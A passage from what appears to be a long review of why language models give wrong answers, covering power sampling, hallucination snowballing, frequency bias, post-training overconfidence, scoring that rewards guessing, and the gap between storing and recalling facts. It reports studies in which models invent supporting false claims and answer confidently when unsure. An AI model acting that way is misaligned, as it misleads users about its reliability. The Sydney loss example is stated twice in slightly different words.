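Here *p* is the model's probability for a response and *q*(*x*′|*x*) is the chance of proposing *x*′ when the current response is *x*. The program repeats this step many times as the response grows, which takes about nine times as many tokens as normal sampling.

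On MATH500, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% the model reached after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. But low-temperature sampling, a fairer baseline, already reached 69.0%. Across three models and three benchmarks (MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA), power sampling beat low-temperature sampling by 1.5 to 14.7 points.

A formula from Zenn and Geiping connects these gains to their own results. Let *f* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. As α increases, expected accuracy on a question changes at the rate

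Cov(*f*, log *p*)

This is the covariance between correctness and log-probability among responses to that question, with each response weighted by its probability under power sampling. Power sampling therefore helps when the more probable responses to a question are more often right, and hurts when they are more often wrong.

The formula fits the gains on MATH500, the one benchmark where Zenn and Geiping found a positive average correlation. It fits the HumanEval results less well, because Karan and Du report some of their largest gains there, while Zenn and Geiping found no correlation on average. The two studies used mostly different models, and Zenn and Geiping tested two later versions of power sampling rather than the original, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

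Even Karan and Du's results do not support always choosing the most probable response. Power sampling concentrates on the most probable responses as α grows, but accuracy on MATH500 was highest at a moderate α of 4.

### Committing to an answer too early

A model writes from left to right and cannot take back a token, so an early mistake can lead to others. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The models had to determine whether a number was prime, whether a US state had ever had a senator who went to a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities.

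Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then justified their choice. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no.

GPT-4 got 83.4% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues then asked the models, in new conversations, about the false claims in their explanations. GPT-4 recognised 87.0% of its mistakes and ChatGPT 67.4%. The researchers call this snowballing, because the model makes errors to support its first answer that it would otherwise avoid.

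Their explanation is that these problems take several steps to solve, but a model that opens with "Yes" or "No" has to choose its answer before writing out any of the steps. The text that follows then has to fit that answer. With prompts to reason step by step, the error rate fell to 3.9% for GPT-4 and 9.4% for ChatGPT.

The design may exaggerate the effect. All the numbers were prime, and the right answer to every question about senators and flights was "No", so a model's general preference for one reply could have caused many of the errors. The follow-up questions also dealt only with explanations that contained a mistake, so a validator that rejected every claim would have scored 100%.

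Snowballing depends on the order in which the model writes, but it may not be a search error. At a temperature of 0.9, which is close to ordinary sampling, GPT-4 was still wrong 81.7% of the time. Wrong answers must therefore have held most of the probability on many questions, so a majority vote would also have returned them. Beam search might still help if a correct opening led to a more probable explanation. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because OpenAI's interface did not support beam search.

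More recent evidence comes from long answers by Qwen3 models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures how many times more often a claim lacks support after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. This ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In answers that contained both kinds of claim, which partly controls for topics the model knows nothing about, it rose from 1.08 to 1.71. This is consistent with snowballing, but neighbouring claims may also both be wrong because they concern the same obscure detail.

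### Right answers ranked just below the top

Some researchers look for knowledge among the tokens that greedy decoding does not choose. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also assigns a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. The paper's measure, Hits@*k*, is the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the *k* most probable tokens.

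On questions about popular subjects from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, LLaMA3-8B answered 9.8% correctly, but its Hits@5 was 48.3% and its Hits@100 was 90.5%. Tao and colleagues conclude that models store much more knowledge than their answers show.

This conclusion is doubtful because a token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. If the answer is "Canberra", then "Can" counts, but so do "Canada" and "Canal". With 100 tokens to choose from, some matches will occur by chance.

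Even an exact match could reflect a good guess about the type of answer. A model that knows only that the question asks for a city in Washington state should rank Olympia, Tacoma and Spokane above most other words. To show that it knows the capital, researchers would have to find that it ranks Olympia above the other cities. K is based on this kind of comparison, between right answers and plausible wrong ones.

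Tao and colleagues also tested whether they could recover the hidden answers. Their prompt had told the models to reply "unsure" if they did not know, so the researchers removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens and made the model continue from the most probable token left. For LLaMA3-70B, accuracy on the popular subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, far below its Hits@100 of 92.1%. For Mistral-7B, it rose only from 16.5% to 16.7%. Some gain was likely anyway, since "unsure" never counted as correct and some forced guesses would be right by chance.

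A correct first token does not guarantee a correct answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes an experiment that altered Llama-3.1-8B's internal computations on questions it had got wrong. The model then produced the right first token in 84.6% of cases, but the right full answer in only 38.0%.

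## Does training favour the frequent answer over the correct one?

If better search fixes few wrong answers, the model itself must assign many of those answers a high probability. This is partly because of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model predicts each next token in a vast amount of text. The loss for one prediction is −log P(the token that came next). The model minimizes its average loss by matching its probabilities to how often each continuation appears, whether or not the text is true.

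Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the passages that complete "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney" and 40% with "Canberra". If the model gives Sydney a probability of *p* and Canberra the rest, the average loss is

loss = −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*)

Suppose 60% of the training examples that name Australia's capital say Sydney and 40% say Canberra. If a model gives Sydney a probability of *p* and Canberra 1 − *p*, its average loss, using natural logarithms, is lowest at *p* = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. A model that gave Canberra a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 1.42, so training would push it towards the wrong answer.

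Three kinds of frequency can favour Sydney:

- **frequency of the answer:** "Sydney" is a more common word than "Canberra";
- **co-occurrence:** "Sydney" appears in more documents that mention Australia;
- **frequency of the false claim:** some people write that Sydney is the capital.

If a false claim is common in the training text, even a model that predicts that text perfectly will give the claim a high probability. Such a model shouldn't favour a wrong answer just because it is a common word or often appears near the subject. However often Sydney is mentioned elsewhere, accurate text still continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". These frequencies matter when a model has learned the fact poorly and falls back on what is likely in general.

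### When the right answer is unlikely text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, explain this fallback with Bayes' rule:

P(output|input) ∝ P(input|output) × P(output)

More common outputs gain an advantage because a model's estimate of P(input|output) is never perfect, which leaves several outputs possible even when only one fits the input and P(output) should make no difference. Suppose a model is decoding a message, and the evidence favours "if they don't code" over "if they don't come" by 4 to 1. If "come" is 100 times more likely than "code" in such a sentence, the model will favour "come" by 25 to 1.

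To test this, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They made less likely versions by replacing some of the words, and very unlikely ones by also shuffling the word order. They then encoded the sentences and had GPT-4 decode them. One code was rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Another was Pig Latin, which moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay".

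| Task | Accuracy, likely sentences (%) | Accuracy, very unlikely sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing the order of words | 97 | 53 |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83 | 28 |

In a second experiment, the researchers also predicted which mistakes the models would make. They changed one word in each sentence to a similar but implausible one, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and encoded the result in rot-13. GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the plausible sentence more often than the correct one.

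OpenAI has not published its training data, so McCoy and colleagues could only estimate the probability of each sentence, using the older model GPT-2. They also measured whole sentences rather than single answers. Parikh's census of favourite trees and vegetables showed that word frequency only weakly predicts the model's choice when a question has many right answers.

Training a model to reason reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which writes out hidden reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens on unlikely sentences, so they were harder for it even when it got them right.

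### Words that often appear with the subject

The best evidence on co-occurrence comes from models whose training text is public. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), Kang and Choi tested four models with up to 6 billion parameters, all trained on an 800-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. The models had to complete statements such as "The capital of Canada is". For each statement, Kang and Choi counted how many documents in the Pile contained both the subject and a given answer.

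The models were less accurate when the right answer appeared in a smaller share of the documents that mentioned the subject. More common words may have displaced the right answer, but a model also has fewer chances to learn a fact that people rarely write down. Kang and Choi therefore looked at the wrong answers of the largest model, GPT-J 6B. It completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with "Google", which appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, while the right answer, "Nokia", appeared with it in 1,744. Overall, 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did.

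| Share of the subject's documents that contain the right answer (average, %) | Failures in which GPT-J's answer co-occurred more often (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 72 | 15 |
| 37 | 42 |
| 18 | 56 |
| 9 | 70 |
| 5 | 78 |
| 2 | 85 |
| 1 | 95 |

Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because the fewer of the subject's documents contain the right answer, the easier it is for a wrong answer to appear in more of them. Averaged over all failures, the right answer appeared in 46% of the subject's documents and GPT-J's wrong answer in 35%. Co-occurrence is therefore a plausible cause of a minority of the errors, mainly those about rarely stated facts.

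Models may learn to rely on co-occurrence because it usually gives the right answer. When Kang and Choi limited the candidates to answers of the right kind, picking the one that shared the most documents with the subject was correct about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J. Zhang, Li and Wu found in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models fine-tuned on a few texts about new facts tend to learn which words occur together instead of the facts.

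Kang and Choi found the same link between co-occurrence and accuracy in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but for these models the Pile is only a stand-in for the real training data. They also fine-tuned GPT-J without the facts whose answers co-occurred most with their subjects. This helped it memorize the rare facts in the fine-tuning set but not recall other rare facts.

### When a common fact overshadows a similar one

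A frequent fact can also displace a rarer one that shares most of its wording. Suppose a training set contains 50 examples that answer "Who won the tournament?" with "Alice" and one that answers "Who won the junior tournament?" with "Bob". A model may answer "Alice" to both questions because the shared words affect its prediction more than "junior" does. Researchers call this knowledge overshadowing.

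*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) proposes a formula for how often it happens:

*R* = α log(*P* / *P*_c)

*R* is the rate of wrong answers, and *P* is the number of examples of the common fact for each example of the rare one, which is 50 in the tournament case. The constants α and *P*_c come from fitting the results. Each doubling of *P* adds the same amount to the error rate, so the formula can hold only over a limited range, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Two more formulas of the same form relate the error rate to the size of the model and to the length of the shared wording relative to the words that tell the facts apart. *P* counts training examples directly, so this part of the law does not depend on a proxy for frequency.

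The claim about size is surprising, since larger models generally store more knowledge. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) suggests that larger models generalize the common pattern faster and then apply it to the rare case too. By contrast, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Both findings could be right if larger models store more rare facts overall but are also more likely to get a rare fact wrong when it closely resembles a common one.

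### Common misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans designed TruthfulQA (2021) to test whether models repeat false claims that people make. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and finance. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. The best model tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

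Larger models were generally less truthful. This would be expected if the errors came from imitation, because larger models match their training text more closely. Larger models did better on similar trivia questions that didn't involve a misconception, so they were not simply worse at answering questions. But part of the difference in truthfulness arose because smaller models gave more uninformative answers, which counted as truthful.

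TruthfulQA is weaker evidence about frequency than the counts from the Pile. It did not measure how often each misconception appeared in the training text, so a belief's popularity among people serves as a proxy. About half of its questions also come from a set filtered to remove most of those GPT-3 had answered correctly, so the 58% doesn't indicate how often models repeat falsehoods in general.

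### When does checking avoid the bias?

A validator doesn't have to produce the answer, so the frequency of the answer word should matter less. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input affected accuracy less than the probability of the output did. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13 instead of decoding them, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. Co-occurrence may be harder to avoid, because the validator's prompt still contains both "Sydney" and "Australia".

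Checking an answer can also be more reliable than generating one when the training text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies texts as valid or invalid.

Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| members. The classifier calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Half of its test cases come from the error-free distribution behind the training text, and half are errors picked at random. If *T* is the set of texts it calls valid, then

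2 × (classification error) = (share of valid text outside *T*) + (share of errors inside *T*)

The proof bounds each part of the right side:

- The model gives every error inside *T* a probability above 1/|*E*|. The share of errors inside *T* therefore cannot exceed the probability that the model generates one of them.
- The share of valid text outside *T* differs by at most δ, a measure of miscalibration, from the probability that the model generates a text outside *T*. That text is either an error or valid. The valid texts outside *T* have a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because each has at most 1/|*E*|.

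Adding the two bounds gives

generation error ≥ 2 × (classification error) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and the last two terms are small, the model makes errors at least about 40% of the time. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is small because every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues also show that, in a simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This may explain why models invent birthdays but rarely get national capitals wrong.

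The theorem does not show that P(True) is accurate, because its classifier uses the model's probability for a text and does not ask the model a question. The invalid texts in the theorem are also random errors rather than mistakes the model is likely to make.

Checking has no obvious advantage when the false claim is common. If most of the training text says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a validator trained on it would tend to answer "True". This fits Cho and colleagues' results for Qwen2-7B, whose P(True) did much worse on TruthfulQA than on ordinary questions. A validator might still do better on misconceptions that people often identify as misconceptions, because the text then links the claim to a denial.

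### What post-training changes

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. This post-training could teach a model to favour true answers over common ones, or to admit that it doesn't know. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Paradox* that post-training also makes models much more confident in their mistakes.

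The paper compared five models before and after post-training on 22,267 trivia questions and questions about people, places and works. Confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities under greedy decoding. The table counts an answer as confident if this mean was at least 0.95. Its last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Confident answers that were right, before (%) | Confident answers that were right, after (%) |
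|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96 | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97 | 74 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97 | 89 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97 | 89 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96 | 77 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times more common after post-training. The models also gave many more confident answers that were correct, so reliability fell less than these ratios suggest. Still, answers given with a confidence of 0.95 were right about 95% of the time before post-training, and less often afterwards. Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month, another proxy for how often text mentions them.

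The paper's results conflict on whether post-training made the models less accurate. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in the main comparison but rose by about 9 to 15 points in a breakdown by dataset. Confident errors increased in both.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the rise to changes in the models' parameters rather than to the chat format. To separate the two, they ran post-trained models without the markers that normally surround a user's message. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors before post-training. Afterwards it made 1,630 with the chat format and 864 without it. But by this count, the changed parameters account for only about half of the rise in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in LLaMA-3-8B. The comparison is also slightly imperfect, because the original models' prompts included two worked examples and the post-trained models' prompts without the chat format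 included none.

Several stages of post-training contribute to confident errors. In one version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, these errors rose from 63 to 258 after training on example responses, to 621 after training on preferences, and to 852 after reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check.

For the preference stage, the researchers blame the loss function of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses:

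loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ measures how much training has increased the log-probability of the better response relative to the worse one, β is a constant, and σ again maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is never zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the two probabilities apart, even if the model contains no information that justifies the difference. This push weakens as Δ grows, so the resulting overconfidence depends on how long training lasts.

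The results of capping βΔ support this explanation, but mainly for long training. After one pass through the preference data, Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,591 with the cap. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the cap.

### Can a model catch its confident errors?

Huang and colleagues next tested whether the right answer was hidden in earlier layers. They converted the hidden state of an earlier layer into logits and subtracted a multiple of them from the final logits:

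new logits = final logits − α × earlier logits

If earlier layers favoured a common wrong answer and later layers added the correct fact, the subtraction should help the correct answer. The test covered 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, using 24 settings that varied the layer, the strength α and whether the logits were rescaled first. A setting was acceptable only if it preserved at least 97% of the correct answers.

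The best acceptable settings gained a net two to four correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, subtracting a middle layer fixed four of the 200 errors without spoiling any correct answers. For Mistral-7B, a stronger subtraction fixed 22 errors but spoiled 16 correct answers. In the worst case, subtracting Qwen's second-to-last layer without rescaling preserved only 1% of the correct answers.

The paper's explanation is that subtraction cannot reveal a fact the model never stored. This seems more plausible for obscure subjects than for trivia. When a model was confidently wrong, the first token of the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth on trivia, but 16th for Qwen and 42nd for Mistral on more obscure subjects. As in Tao and colleagues' tests, though, a high rank may only mean that the model guessed the right type of answer.

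Asking the models to check their answers did not help much either. A second prompt showed each model its answer and asked it to confirm the answer, correct it or reply "I do not know". This removed 6.8% of confident errors for Mistral-7B, 6.0% for Qwen3-8B and 13.4% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. A control run without the check removed 3.7%, 0.5% and 3.2%, so only part of each reduction came from the check. A fourth model withdrew nearly all of its confident errors but kept only 1.9% of its correct answers.

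So for most confident errors, the generator and the validator agree on the wrong answer. But the test recorded only whether a model changed its answer, so P(True) might still have been lower for the errors than for the correct answers.

Hidden states contained some information about these errors. Probes on the middle and late layers of Mistral-7B distinguished confident errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 before preference training and 0.77 to 0.80 after ten passes of it. Preference training therefore seems to have changed the model's stated probabilities more than the information a probe can use. However, the errors and the correct answers came from different questions, so the probes may have detected hard questions rather than wrong answers.

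### Tests that reward guessing

Even if a validator recognises a likely mistake, developers may have little reason to let it stop the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that most tests reward guessing, and they developed the argument in the 2026 paper. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs *L* points, a model that is right with probability *c* can expect

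*c* − *L*(1 − *c*)

from answering and 0 from saying that it doesn't know. Answering pays only if *c* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, this threshold is 75%. With no penalty, it is zero, so even a wild guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular tests have no penalty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by often declining to answer.

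They then tested a simple check on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether the two answers agreed, and the system withheld the answer if they didn't. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, so accuracy fell. When the prompt stated the penalty for errors and the score included it, the check improved scores at every penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

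This shows that ordinary scoring discourages a useful check, but it doesn't show how much developers' attention to test scores has changed their models. Human raters may add to the pressure. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and the reward models trained on their ratings learn this preference.

Models' wording gives readers little warning that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The degree of hedging separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

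### Does post-training make probability a worse guide?

A model can be overconfident and still rank its answers well. If post-training multiplied every logit by the same number greater than 1, the probabilities would become more extreme, but each token would keep its rank. Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human preferences, which suggests that part of the change from training is a uniform scaling like this.

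Huang and colleagues' results also show that the probabilities were still of some use in identifying correct answers. Discarding the least probable fifth of the post-trained Qwen3-8B's confident answers raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. The same step raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7%. Checking whether repeated samples agreed barely helped to separate correct confident answers from wrong ones, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake. The AUROC was 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance.

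Further training can improve the ranking when that is its aim, as FLORA did on programming problems. In Zenn and Geiping's tests of instruction following, models without instruction tuning were the only ones whose more probable responses were less often correct. Training after pretraining therefore does not always cause the damage that Huang and colleagues found. That damage is clearest on factual questions and when someone treats a probability of 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right.

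## Why can a model recognise a fact that it fails to recall?

A model can also give a wrong answer the highest probability when it has learned the right one. The fact is stored in its parameters, but the question does not prompt the model to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors are of this kind and how many concern facts the model never stored.

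In one of their examples, a model may know that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to answer when someone asks which famous band first played there.

### Separate tests for storing and recalling

The researchers could not inspect the parameters of commercial models, so they defined a fact as encoded if the model could complete it in a context like the one it was trained on. They took passages from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, and cut each one off just before a specific detail, such as a name or date. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders and stops before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. In one test the model continues the passage, and in another it answers a question placed at the end of the passage.

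Four further questions come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask which band he helped to form, each in a formal and a casual wording. The model answers every question eight times, and its grade is

*g* = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Answers too vague to grade don't count. A fact is classed as encoded in the model if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tests, and as known if *g* is above 0.5 on all four questions.

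The resulting benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts. Calderon and colleagues ran it on 13 models, with and without thinking (text that a model writes for itself before it answers). They always turned thinking off in the passage tests so that a model could not work out a fact it hadn't stored. The table shows six of the models, and its last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Encoded (%) | Recalled directly (%) | Recalled only with thinking (%) | Encoded but not recalled (%) | Encoded facts recalled directly (%) |
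|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for the strongest models, and that making a model larger does not necessarily improve it. The second conclusion depends on which share is measured. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, it encoded many more facts, so those it encoded but couldn't recall became a larger share of all facts. But the share of its encoded facts that it recalled directly rose from 6% to 47%.

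The definitions also widen the gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though the tests were equally hard. Real results are not independent, but GPT-5's scores show the same effect. It passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions for 74%, but all four for only 65%. So when someone asks GPT-5 about an encoded fact in one direction, the chance that it fails is closer to a fifth than a third.

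### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are most common for facts that few people read about. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points.

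Rarity still affects storage. Gemini 3 Pro had not encoded 5.5% of rare facts, compared with 0.5% of common ones. But recall was the larger problem, since the model had encoded about another 35% of the rare facts but could not recall them directly.

Recall also depends on the order of the names. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question whose answer is A. Many researchers have taken this "reversal curse" to mean that the model learned the connection in only one direction. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed. But when the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they included facts the models hadn't encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same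 type, such as people or places.

They infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions and that only recall fails. Multiple choice doesn't quite establish this, because one of the options supplies the missing name. A model given "Oasis" as an option can confirm it using the original connection from Oasis to the Boardwalk, even if it has stored nothing that leads from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

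### Learning to check before learning to answer

Tests on Wikipedia facts can't show how recognition and recall develop, because nobody outside the companies that train the models knows how often each fact appeared in the training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They fine-tuned eight models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training sentences included no questions.

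After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the models to produce the answers and to check proposed ones. They asked each checking question twice, once whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so that always replying "True" would not raise a model's score. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria. Accuracy on these control questions hardly changed during training, so the models had not begun to accept Hoibalbali as the answer to every question.

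All eight models got better at checking facts before they got better at producing them. For a time, some models checked facts much more accurately than chance while producing almost none of them. Further training usually closed the gap, though the smaller Phi-4 model kept a gap throughout. None of this was visible in the training loss, which could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

Davidson and colleagues explain the pattern with two exposure thresholds. A model has to see a fact a certain number of times before it can verify it, and more times before it can produce it. Between the two thresholds, it can verify the fact but not produce it.

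Recall also declined faster than verification when the researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models soon lost most of their ability to produce the invented facts, while their ability to verify them levelled off much higher. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports something similar after fine-tuning a model on a specialist subject. The share of TriviaQA questions it answered exactly right fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. Those tests asked different questions, so the scores alone don't show that the model could still recognise the trivia it no longer recalled.

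### Do the thresholds appear in commercial models?

Davidson and colleagues used public coverage as a stand-in for how much exposure GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had to a fact. They asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which the press covers heavily, basketball scores, which get less attention, and winning lottery numbers, which get very little, all from 2002 to 2024. The models were generally better at both generating and verifying facts that were recent and well covered, and they could verify facts at lower levels of coverage than they needed to generate them.

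As with the basketball scores discussed earlier, some of that lead comes from guessing. A model that can produce a share *k* of the facts and guesses on the rest would be right in *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of the checks. The table compares this figure with the models' averages over the three kinds of fact:

| Model | Facts produced (%) | Checks correct (%) | Checks correct if it guessed the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
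| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0 | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 68 |

On average, then, the models verified no more facts than their ability to produce them, plus guessing, would explain. These averages include very easy and very hard facts, so they may obscure a gap for facts with intermediate coverage. For example, GPT 5.4 verified slightly more of the scores from around 2013 than it could produce, even after allowing for guessing. The invented facts are stronger evidence of a gap, because models verified them well above chance when they could produce almost none of them.

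### When the old and the new answer both pass

In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence about a fact the models had already learned. The models soon produced only the new answer, but as validators they accepted both the old and the new. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the new sentences did not include any statement that the old answer was wrong.

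GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a milder form of this when the researchers proposed a wrong song for a given week and rank on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. If the song had held that rank in a nearby week, the odds that the model rejected it were roughly 40% lower than for a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for the weeks just before and after.

A validator that accepts two incompatible answers rates both correct, in the sense of giving each a high P(True). This is possible because it checks each answer separately. Its approval of the new answer is therefore weak evidence of which answer the model treats as current. It may show only that the pairing of names is familiar, as both the old and new pairings would be after the update.

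Comparing the two P(True) scores, or asking the model to choose between the answers, would show whether it favours the new one. The experiment recorded only acceptance and rejection, so the models may have accepted both answers but still ranked them correctly, as a validator does when it gives the new answer 0.95 and the old one 0.70. Levinstein and Herrmann want the beliefs that researchers attribute to a model to be roughly consistent. By this stricter standard, accepting both answers counts against calling either one a belief. The generator is also a better guide than the validator in this experiment, because it gives only the new answer.

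### How thinking helps a model recall

If a fact is stored but hard to reach, thinking before answering might help a model recall it. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly recalled, compared with less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded. It also helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and for GPT-5 thinking reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

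Thinking made the models trained to do it more consistently correct. More varied answers would not explain this, because they would make a model more likely to be right occasionally by luck, but not right most of the time. Gemma 3, which was only prompted to reason step by step, had more occasional successes but became less consistent. The models might instead infer the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues think this is less likely because the questions need no chain of reasoning, but their results don't exclude it. A model that has stored a fact has probably also stored related facts from which it could infer the answer.

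*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with thinking switched on and off. For every model and on both sets of factual questions, thinking raised the chance that at least one of up to 100 answers was right, in some cases nearly doubling it. This matters because an earlier study of hidden knowledge had found that models sometimes ranked a correct answer first but never gave it in 1,000 attempts.

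Two mechanisms seem to be involved. One is extra computation. One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler questions about authors, spouses, companies and record labels. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching thinking on. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

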